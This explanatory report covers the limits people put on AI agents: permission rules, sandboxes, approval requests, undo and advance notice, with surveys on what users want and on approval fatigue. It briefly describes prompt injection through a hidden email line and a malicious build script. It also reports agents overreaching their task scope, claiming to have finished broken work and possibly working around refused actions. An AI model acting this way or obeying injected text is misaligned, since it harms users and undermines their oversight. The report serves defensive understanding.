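# The limits people place on AI agents at work: restricted actions, restricted data, undo and advance notice

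## What is a guardrail on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which replies with text for the reader to act on, an agent can search a mailbox, edit a spreadsheet, send a message or pay for something. Most of these steps change something outside the conversation. A guardrail is any limit on what an agent may do or see, or any arrangement that lets a person stop or undo its actions.

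Limits of this kind are older than AI. Employers restrict who can open the payroll folder, banks cap card payments, and operating systems keep ordinary programs away from system files. A conventional program follows steps that a developer wrote in advance, but an AI agent is given a goal by the user and the model works out the steps along the way, so nobody can review them beforehand.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the largest category so far, but agents for office work are following. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). Dots were at first limited to Pro subscribers.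 On December 2 OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

### The agent loop

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent to tidy their inbox and book their trip to the Lisbon conference. The model produces only text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. Some of that text consists of tool calls, each of which is a request to do one thing, such as read a file, run a command or send an email. A separate program around the model, called the harness, carries out the tool calls.

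*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of incidents in which agents damaged or leaked files, describes the cycle. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which also has a description of each available tool. The model responds with a tool call. The harness may ask the user to approve the call. It then carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next call. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the task is finished or the user ends the session.

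In the example, the first call might search for newsletters older than a month. The harness runs the search and returns 340 subject lines. The next call moves those messages to the archive. Later calls open the conference organizer's email to find the dates, check them against the calendar and look up flights. Another call then spends €420 on a ticket, and another sends the organizer a confirmation under the worker's name. These calls have much the same form, but their consequences differ greatly. A search changes nothing, and an archived newsletter can be moved back to the inbox in seconds, but a sent email can't be taken back.

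### Where a limit can act

The worker can first limit the agent before the loop starts, by deciding which accounts it can reach. The guiding principle for limits on data is least privilege, which means a program gets only the access its present task needs. For the trip, the agent needs the mailbox, the calendar and a travel site, but not the shared drive where the company keeps personnel files. In *Approvals, security, and privacy*, xAI's checklist for users of its agent, Grok Bot, similarly advises them to connect only the tools a workflow needs, begin with read-only tasks and drafts, and require approval for sending, purchasing and deletion.

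The mail provider decides what the agent's software can open, and the agent's own settings control when it may use that access. Tightening a permission in ChatGPT therefore does not revoke the access granted through the provider, as OpenAI explains in *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. To stop future access, the worker has to disconnect the account.

The worker can also set limits in the request itself, such as "don't delete anything, and show me the flight before you pay". Such an instruction works only as far as the model follows it, and the model may act against it even when it is still in the context. The harness may also lose the instruction when it condenses a long session to save space. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this second problem.

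When software outside the model enforces a limit, the limit holds regardless of what the model decides to do. If the harness has a rule against deleting mail, it refuses any delete call the model makes. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while written instructions shape only what the model tries to do. Instructions are still useful because they can express conditions that are hard to put in a rule, such as not archiving anything from the landlord's lawyer until Friday.

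The difference between an instruction and an enforced limit matters because of two hazards, overreach and prompt injection. Overreach is an action or a use of data that goes beyond the task the user gave. In a case that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user asked for a file in one project and the agent searched the entire home directory. In the inbox example, an agent might archive the newsletters and then unsubscribe the worker from all of them. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions to the agent in something it will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. One of the 340 newsletters could contain a line, in white type on a white background, telling the agent to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The model receives both the worker's request and the newsletter's contents as text. Michael and Roesner (2026) say in *How Agents Ask for Permission*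 that agents unavoidably mix up instructions and data.

Most limits on an agent's actions apply after it calls a tool but before the call takes effect. A standing rule sets in advance whether the agent may take a kind of action freely, must ask each time, or may never take it. The worker might allow searching and archiving, require the agent to ask before any payment, and forbid permanent deletion. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI applies the same three settings to network access when its own staff use Codex. Codex can reach the sites OpenAI expects it to need, cannot reach the ones OpenAI has blocked, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

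Rules can contradict each other, so a harness needs an order of precedence. Claude Code checks the "never" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first rule that matches. A broad ban therefore overrides a narrow exception. In Anthropic's example, a user who bans every command for Amazon's cloud service also blocks the command that only lists stored files, even if another rule allows it.

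The "ask" setting produces an approval request, a prompt that stops the agent until the user allows or refuses one action. In Claude Code, the prompt for a command shows the command with a short description, and the choices include yes, no, and yes without asking again for similar commands. The last choice creates a standing rule, which Claude Code normally saves for later sessions on the same project. Every approval request takes some attention, and approval fatigue is the decline in a user's attention after many requests.

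In automated review, a model decides which actions run and which go to the user. The harness enforces that decision, so the acting model can't simply ignore it, but the decision is still a model's judgment and not a fixed rule. In Codex, a separate reviewer agent can decide in the user's place whether the main agent may act outside its usual boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this doesn't change the boundary itself.

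That boundary is a sandbox, a closed environment that the operating system enforces. The agent cannot read, write or connect to anything outside it. OpenAI's Codex documentation distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. The sandbox also applies to other programs that Codex starts, not only to its built-in file tools. This suits work on files. If the agent writes a script to sort the worker's downloaded attachments, a sandbox can confine the script to one folder. It gives less control over the flight purchase, which takes effect on the airline's server. A sandbox on the worker's laptop can block the connection to the airline, but if it allows the connection, it cannot control what the agent buys.

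Once an agent has acted, the remaining safeguard is undo. Staging keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files or records until a person accepts them, and rollback returns a system to a saved earlier state. If the effect can't be erased, a compensating action can offset it, such as a refund for the ticket or a correction to the organizer. Approval does not replace any of these, because it governs only the proposed action, as xAI reminds its users, and does not reverse finished work.

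Advance notice is a message the agent sends before a significant change, and it may or may not require the user's answer. Unlike an approval request, which concerns a single action, a notice can cover a whole stretch of work. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in Claude Code, in which the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves it. An agent could also give notice without requiring an answer, for example by telling the worker that it will buy a ticket in ten minutes unless they object.

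The mix of safeguards determines how much work is left for the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. As an operator, the user does the planning and asks the agent for help with single steps. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant leaves the planning to the agent and supplies preferences and feedback. An approver deals with the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature on something consequential. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats the level as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

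### What products offered in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the main products all had some form of standing rule or approval setting, though their names and defaults differed.

| Product | Maker | Settings for actions | Check without the user | Boundary on files and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Allow, ask or deny, by tool or command | Automated review, on at the start of most interactive sessions | Optional sandbox |
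| Codex | OpenAI | Approval policy for leaving the sandbox or using the network | Optional automated review | Sandbox, typically the current workspace |
| ChatGPT with connected apps | OpenAI | Always ask, allow read, allow low-risk, allow all | ChatGPT can approve low-risk actions | The accounts a user connects |
| Grok Bot | xAI | Ask first or allow automatically; for the user's own computer, also never | Optional automated review | One cloud computer for all of a user's bots |
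| Dots | OpenAI | Custom rules | A separate check before the dot acts | A computer for each dot, plus the apps a user connects |

Default settings matter because many people never change them. When Zhong and colleagues compared six coding harnesses, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked by default before changing a file in the user's project, while Codex, Cursor and OpenCode did not. Two of the six ran commands in a sandbox by default, three offered a sandbox as an option, and OpenCode had none. Most interactive Claude Code sessions now start with a second model reviewing actions in the user's place, although organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

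ChatGPT changed too. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found no way to approve its actions in advance, and each action under a permission setting needed separate approval. By late August, OpenAI was documenting the four settings in the table, with some variation between accounts. The company says actions such as sending an email, deleting a record, changing who can see a file and making a purchase may need extra review. So under "allow low-risk", the office worker could still expect ChatGPT to ask about the flight and perhaps about the confirmation to the organizer. Ortiz reported that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature, which Plus subscribers in the US gained in December, also need the user's approval.

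An agent's maker sets some limits that the user cannot adjust. ChatGPT's agent mode works in a remote browser, for which Michael and Roesner found no permission settings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the mode also asks for confirmation before high-impact actions, monitors for prompt injection, and requires the user to watch while it works on certain sites. xAI advises that Grok Bot should hand control of its computer to the user for passwords and payment confirmations. The user completes the step and hands control back.

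Employers can also set separate controls on who may use an app, which reading or writing actions the app may take, and when ChatGPT asks before acting, according to OpenAI's guidance for administrators. They can keep data away from the agent as well. The help articles indexed under OpenAI's *ChatGPT* explain how to exclude Outlook emails that carry chosen sensitivity labels and how to restrict access to SharePoint sites and shared drives. Agents that staff build and share inside a company need human approval to write or change something unless the agent's author sets it up differently, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

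Products also differ in what happens when an agent needs approval and the user is away. A ChatGPT task that starts on its own, for example when a new message arrives, pauses until the user has reviewed the action, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. In Grok Bot, an approval request from work that began without the user expires after about ten minutes. The action does not run, and the user has to ask the bot to try again.

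## What limits do workers say would let them give agents more freedom?

Researchers have mostly asked software developers about this. Above all, developers want agents to do the work correctly. They also want to see what an agent is doing, to limit what it can touch and, less often, to undo its mistakes. The larger studies of other workers mostly measure how much of a task people would hand over, and provide less evidence about which safeguards would lead them to hand over more.

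### What developers ask for

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The researchers recruited for five weeks in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn. These reached few people outside North America, so the researchers added Prolific, a platform that pays people to join studies. Participants could receive $6.

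The researchers received 583 submissions and rejected almost two thirds of them. They removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, duplication or a failed attention check. Completion times in the social media channel fell into a fast group and a slow group, so they also removed 251 responses from that channel that took less than 13 minutes. They then read 38 suspicious responses by hand and dropped seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". This screening makes the remaining answers more believable, though it may also have removed some honest responses from people who worked quickly.

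The remaining respondents were committed users. Half used agents daily, the median respondent had done so for a year, and 79% used Claude Code. About 64% lived in the United States. The survey can't show what would win over developers who tried agents and stopped using them.

In pilot tests, participants wanted to explain when and why they would allow agents more autonomy, so Wu and colleagues asked developers an open question about what would make them willing to do so. They sorted the 175 usable answers into four categories, and an answer could fall into more than one. Three of the category names come from a respondent who suggested "making autonomy bounded, observable and reversible". In another open question at the end of the survey, they asked what one thing developers would fix or add, and 97 people gave usable answers.

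| Category | What developers asked for | To grant more autonomy (175 answers) | One thing to fix or add (97 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Correct work that fits the project; an agent that checks its own work and remembers context | 66% | 60% |
| Observable | An agent that shows what it does and why, asks instead of guessing, and is candid | 35% | 13% |
| Bounded | Adjustable permissions and approval checkpoints, security safeguards, protection of sensitive data | 34% | 11% |
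| Reversible | Rollback, checkpoints, sandboxes and other ways to limit the damage of mistakes | 19% | 8% |

Of the 175 answers about autonomy, 59% raised at least one of the last three categories. One developer wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log". Another wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access, modify, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". That developer proposed setting firm limits in advance so they could spend less time watching.

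The categories don't correspond exactly to particular safeguards. Wu and colleagues counted sandboxes under "reversible", although a sandbox contains damage rather than repairing it. They put approval checkpoints under "bounded", but put the wish for an agent to ask instead of guessing under "observable". Developers therefore asked for undo itself in at most 19% of answers, and the figures don't show how many wanted advance notice of major changes.

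The answers also depended on the question. Among the 90 developers who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked about a single improvement. The shares mentioning observability were 28% and 14%. The shares differed little for reliability (64% and 61%) and reversibility (13% and 9%).

Developers may care about limits and visibility specifically as conditions for giving an agent more freedom. But the researchers point out that the second question allowed only one wish. A developer who wants both correct work and tighter permissions would probably name correct work, which would produce much the same pattern.

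The same developers rated how much autonomy they already gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). About half gave a 4 or 5 for testing and documentation, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. But the type of activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. For example, 12% of developers closely supervised agents on testing, while 13% let them work independently on planning. Adjustable limits would help because a single default is likely to be too strict for some developers and too loose for others.

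### Which permissions developers refuse

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked about specific permissions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, half of whom worked in Sweden, and used the interviews to write answer options for a survey, which 115 people completed. Only the 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited respondents through their industry contacts, Reddit and other social networks, and did not pay them.

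Respondents ticked the kinds of request they were more or less likely to grant than other requests, and the kinds they would never grant. They did the same for the circumstances that affected their decisions.

| Response | Request or circumstance | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | Controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
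| More likely to grant | Clearly bounded scope | 81.3% |
| More likely to grant | Trust in the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |
| More likely to grant | Safeguards that constrain risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | Request that does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
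| Would never grant | Administrator rights | 56.1% |
| Would never grant | Deletion | 23.4% |

Almost everyone would sooner let an agent read than do something else, such as write or delete, though most of them would never give it sensitive data. Read-only access stops an agent from changing a file, but the agent may still pass on its contents.

The 58.9% figure for refusing to share email is weak evidence of how many office workers would refuse an email agent. A coding agent can usually do its job without a mailbox, so a developer gives up little by refusing access. An office worker who wants an agent to tidy their inbox has to grant that access. The figure may partly reflect the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access it needs.

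Interviewees also judged requests by whether they suited the task. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change a single project. The agent changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed. A limit on access could have prevented this only if the user had restricted the agent to that one project.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted future tools to provide persistent information or audit logs, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what an agent had accessed. One respondent wrote that they wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to monitor them constantly. The developer in the other survey proposed the same trade.

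These are stated preferences, and many of the same people give individual approval requests little attention. But there is some evidence that developers act on such wishes. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers recruited between November 2025 and January 2026. One had taken away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended. Another wanted to restrict agents' access to project files and to environment variables, the settings where programs often keep passwords and keys. The engineers who restricted their agents had worked out how to do so without formal guidance from their employers.

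Other limits have little to do with safety. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to 8,000 developers at Microsoft and analyzed substantive answers from 448 of them. The developers described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. The researchers split these answers into 1,535 responses about particular tasks. Three language models then used fixed rules to rate each response on a five-level scale, from no AI to full automation. Two researchers independently coded a sample and agreed closely with the models.

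In 74% of the answers, developers would at most let AI produce work that takes effect only after a person approves it. In another 10%, AI could go ahead unless the developer objected, and in 16% it could act with minimal human involvement. Developers were most protective of mentoring, communication and learning, and of design and planning. In these areas, the median answer allowed AI only to make suggestions. One developer who did not want AI to help mentor people wrote, "Relationships are important."

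Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. Developers were also less willing to let AI decide without their approval on tasks they saw as part of who they were professionally, but more willing on tasks they found more demanding.

An undo button is unlikely to persuade someone who wants to mentor a junior colleague in person to let an agent do it. Concerns about accountability may be easier to address, because a developer who must answer for the result could check it with a log or a preview. Choudhuri and colleagues did not test whether such tools would change anyone's mind.

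They found larger differences between kinds of work than Wu and colleagues did, perhaps partly because they included work such as mentoring. But differences between individual developers were also large. Their statistical model explained about 7% of the variation using the kind of work, developers' feelings about each task, and their experience and attitudes. Adding a personal baseline for each developer raised this to 49%.

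All the respondents worked at Microsoft, which also employs two of the researchers. The researchers expect that the company's enthusiasm for AI made its developers more willing to delegate. If so, developers elsewhere may want to keep more control than these figures suggest.

### What workers outside software want

The broadest evidence comes from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), which collected ratings from 1,500 workers in 104 US occupations between January and May 2025. The ratings covered 844 tasks that can be done on a computer, and workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. For each task, they chose a level of human involvement from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (a person must be involved throughout). Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks.

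On 47.5% of the tasks, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. An equal partnership between worker and agent was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only workers who mostly chose the highest level of human involvement.

Shao and colleagues interpret these ratings as the involvement workers want, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Part of the gap may therefore come from disagreement about what agents could do, rather than a wish for control. Agents have also become far more capable since early 2025, so workers might choose differently now.

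The workers, who held a wide range of jobs, also talked about AI in short recorded interviews. When asked how they envisioned using it in their daily work, 28.0% expressed fears, concerns or other negative feelings. Of those, 45.0% distrusted its accuracy, capability or reliability, 23.0% feared losing their jobs, and 16.3% said AI lacked human qualities. The most common worry, distrust, therefore came from only about one in eight of all the workers. One of them imagined an agent as a research assistant but would review every answer "because we cannot rely on its accuracy". These results don't show whether data limits, undo or advance notice would have reassured the workers.

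*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, between April and July 2026. Each person rated how much of nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, they would want AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Workplace tasks averaged 1.96, below travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) but above mental health and emotional support (1.51). In 11.1% of the workplace ratings, people wanted AI to do the whole task.

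When participants wanted AI to do at least some of a task, they described in their own words how it should work. In 17.2% of the 2,156 usable answers, they stressed accuracy, safety or trustworthiness. In another 8.8%, they explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the user, and in 3.3% they asked for sources, reasons or proof that the AI had done something. One participant wanted AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

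Reliability again came up more often than control or visibility, but all the shares are much lower than among the developers. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Wheeler and colleagues asked how AI should do a task, and many people described the help or the result they wanted. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, which invites people to name conditions. Wheeler and colleagues also had no separate category for undo or for limits on data, so their figures don't show whether anyone asked for these.

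Participants worried more about privacy in workplace tasks than in the average task (3.09 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). But after the researchers adjusted for trust, expected savings and other factors, people who worried more about privacy did not want less automation, which seems surprising given the developers' refusals. Trust in the agent was much more strongly associated with how much automation people wanted. Each additional point of trust went with almost half a point more automation.

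Data limits may still matter despite this result. Someone can refuse to let an agent see payroll data and still want it to schedule every meeting. If privacy worries make people trust an agent less, a statistical model that controls for trust will understate the effect of those worries. The researchers also measured how worried people were, but did not offer them an agent with restricted access for comparison.

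The closest match to these safeguards comes from *Agentic Business Process Management* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025), which interviewed 22 people who manage and automate business processes, such as the upkeep of product and customer records. They wanted clear documentation of everything an agent decides and does, including logs detailed enough for technical staff to trace and revert changes. Some suggested briefings or notifications to bring people in when something was urgent. They would give an agent freedom in low-risk work, such as preparing data, but restrict it in system changes and external communications. Some suggested starting with simple tasks and expanding the agent's freedom as trust grew.

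One interviewee would not let an agent change source systems or install apps on its own, because other teams manage those systems and would have to coordinate. This reason hardly appears in the developer surveys. A developer working in their own project is mainly protecting their own work, but an office agent may change records that several departments depend on.

These interviews show that some people outside software care about undo, notice and limits on actions, but not how many do. None of the 22 interviewees had practical experience with AI agents of this kind, so they were describing expectations. Two of the researchers worked at SAP, which sells business software.

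Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 newcomers try OpenAI's Operator and another general-purpose agent, Manus, on jobs such as planning a holiday or making slides. The participants were generally impressed, but the researchers concluded that the agents presumed trust without first establishing their credibility and overwhelmed people with messages. The second problem complicates the demand for observable agents, because an agent can report so much that the user can no longer follow it.

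### Why reliability comes first and undo last

The order in which developers mention safeguards doesn't necessarily show how much they value them. In the open question, limits came up in 34% of answers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% of respondents ticked a clearly bounded scope as something that made them more willing to grant a request. The two samples differ, but the gap may also arise because ticking a sensible option is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

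A similar gap appears among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues. When asked about the risk of excessive agent permissions, 64% were very or extremely concerned. Similarly, when Bappy and colleagues gave 14 engineers coding tasks, none included a security requirement in their first instruction to the AI, even though some had described the relevant dangers in an interview just before.

Still, reliability came first by a wide margin, and the developers' daily experience helps explain why. About 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often got output that was plausible but wrong. When asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

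Guardrails also leave much of the work with the user. If an agent writes the wrong report inside a secure folder, someone still has to find and fix the errors. Fifty-nine percent of developers already rate understanding and reviewing code they didn't write as very or extremely demanding. A more reliable agent would reduce that burden, but tighter permissions might not. Reliability is also a broad category that includes correct results, self-checking, a good fit with the project and memory for context.

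More reliable agents would still need the other safeguards. Wu and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the "ironies of automation", which holds that when a system fails less often, people get less practice at catching the failures that remain. On this view, the ability to see and undo an agent's actions may matter more as agents improve, even if fewer users think to ask for it.

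Developers may mention undo least because they can already undo much of their work. Many programmers keep their work in Git, which stores earlier versions of files, and one person Salerno and colleagues interviewed relied on Git and backups to recover from mistakes. If that is the reason, workers who handle emails, payments and shared records probably ask for undo more often than developers do, but neither developer survey tested this.

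People may also think about undo mainly when they face a particular action. Salerno and colleagues concluded that practitioners consider what could go wrong and whether they could reverse it, so deleting an easily restored file worries them less than making a permanent system change. Their survey results fit this account, since only 23.4% would never allow deletion, which a backup can often repair, while 61.7% would never share sensitive data, which cannot be made secret again. The researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons, so this link is only an inference.

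Undo also depends on someone noticing the mistake, which may be one reason more developers asked to see what an agent does than asked for a way to reverse it. The respondent who wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible" also wanted it to be hard for an agent to create "a large, silent failure".

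## Does asking the user before each action work?

Asking the user before each action works only in part. A user who reads an approval request closely can stop a harmful action that nobody wrote a rule against. But many users don't read closely, and even those who do can't always tell from a request what the action will do. Approval is still the safeguard developers use most. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, while 53% restricted what the agent could access and only 20% kept logs of what it did.

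### What an approval request demands

When the office worker's agent asks to email the conference organizer, the worker must predict what the action will do and decide whether it belongs to the task they gave. This differs from checking newsletters the agent has already archived, which the worker can do by opening the archive. The worker usually has to approve actions in the middle of other work, since they delegated the task to get on with something else. Wu and colleagues contrast this kind of approval with code review, in which a developer examines a finished change and can return to it later.

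The request may not contain the information the user needs. Suppose a coding agent asks to run "cargo build", the usual command for compiling a program written in Rust. Most projects rely on packages written by others, and a package can include a script that runs during the build. Zhong and colleagues describe a malicious package whose script reads the user's SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers, and changes the user's command-line settings. The approval request shows only "cargo build", so a user could read it carefully, correctly understand that the agent wants to build the program, and still let the attacker's script run.

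Longer commands are also hard to judge because one request can combine several steps. When a user told Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. One possible answer would have created a standing rule for that editing command, which can also change other files.

Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval request contributed to the problem. In 80, users had let actions run without individual approval, for example by switching to what developers call "YOLO mode". People mostly report things that went wrong, so these cases show how approval fails but not how often.

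A refusal can be unclear too. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while Codex stopped asking and carried on, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. It may have found a permitted route to the same goal. Refusing one action blocks only that action, but the user may have meant to rule out a whole approach, such as anything that requires their password.

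### How developers say they handle requests

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who said they often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Most developers (64%) often approved at least one type this way.

| Developers | Often approve at least one type of action without close review |
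|---|---|
| All respondents (203) | 64% |
| Carefully review most or all code the agent writes (105) | 61% |
| Review less of the code carefully (97) | 67% |
| Know of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents (147) | 70% |
| Know of none (46) | 43% |

The difference between careful code reviewers and other developers is small enough to be due to chance. A developer may review an agent's code line by line but barely look at the commands the agent runs while writing it. Some of those commands, such as one that reads a password file, leave no trace in the code.

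The gap is larger between developers who knew of an incident and those who didn't. Those who knew of one had about three times the odds of often approving something without close review, the opposite of what one might expect. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for recruitment channel. The odds ratio was still 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

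The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. The habit of approving without close review may have come first, and developers who approve freely may run into more problems. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that warnings about risk will be enough to make people read requests. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types of action.

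Approving an action without close review is sometimes sensible. A developer who has seen the same test command 40 times gains little from studying it again, so Wu and colleagues treat the answers as a habit rather than a mistake. They didn't ask which commands developers had already allowed through standing rules.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, where respondents could choose several answers, 47.7% said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, 31.8% looked only for a particular detail, such as the file name, and 20.6% approved by default. Most said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) or when a request was unexpected (63.6%).

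People probably overstate how careful they are in such answers. Of the same respondents, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions in general, while 47.7% said they read requests carefully. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is likely higher.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Usage data avoids the problem of self-report. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced the switch to automated review, put the figure at 97%. Anthropic suggests that such a high rate means many users click through by reflex, though it also says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

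The approval rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Imagine 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 and one who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the second catches only about one harmful request on average. To tell the two reviewers apart, a researcher has to know which requests were harmful.

The rate also leaves out every action the user was never asked to approve. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about some shell command. People who dislike approval requests may therefore contribute little to the 97%.

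A better test is to plant a harmful request and see who refuses it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the rest approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when they did.

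This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but people may behave differently at work. The testers had none of their own files at stake, which could have made them careless. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting the automated review that would replace these requests. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, still accepted Anthropic's central point that constantly asking people to click "OK" doesn't produce safe behavior. He mainly doubted its separate claims about prompt injection.

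People can do better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave people without software backgrounds a simulated workday. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the overreach, so they stopped more than half of it.

### How much of this is fatigue?

Researchers studied this problem in phones and browsers long before AI agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite studies of Android permissions in which users paid limited attention to the requests and had limited understanding of them. They also cite research on habituation, in which people respond less to a security warning the more often they see it. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues, which found that varying a warning's appearance reduces this effect. Michael and Roesner add that users often grant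 too much access when requests overwhelm them.

Agents make the older problem worse in one respect, because their requests vary more. A phone app asks for one of a few kinds of access, such as the camera or the contact list, and a user can learn what each one means. A coding agent composes new commands as it works, so experience with earlier requests may not help with new ones. The requests can also come very quickly. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

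Anthropic's testers showed the same decline. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random, so part of the drop may reflect differences between testers.

But even early in the session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session was not the whole problem. Some may have been used to clicking through prompts at work, and others may not have recognized the danger. A product that merely asks less often might therefore still leave its users rejecting only about 17% of dangerous commands, which is poor protection.

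A careful reviewer may be a much better safeguard than the average tester. In March, Anthropic called the switch from careful manual approval to automated review "arguably a regression", and in August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice suits someone who handles a few important requests and knows the system well, but it is less reassuring for a company whose staff each approve hundreds of commands a day.

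Repeated approval is also a poor guide to what users want. Some researchers have built systems that learn from users' past decisions which requests to grant automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. A system trained on those approvals would keep granting requests that the user had approved without paying attention.

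### Do people watch the agent instead?

Developers who stop reading requests may still supervise the agent by letting it run, watching what it does and stepping in when something looks wrong. The main support for this view comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of Claude Code sessions from before automated review became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%.

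Interruptions also rose with experience. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops working. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when needed.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, but 40.2% also said they let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee described this approach as "just hope it does the right thing".

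Anthropic's two trends are averages over many users, so they don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who watch closely. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to restrict access, keep logs or use other protections. The researchers leave it to future studies to determine whether people who watch the agent read requests less closely.

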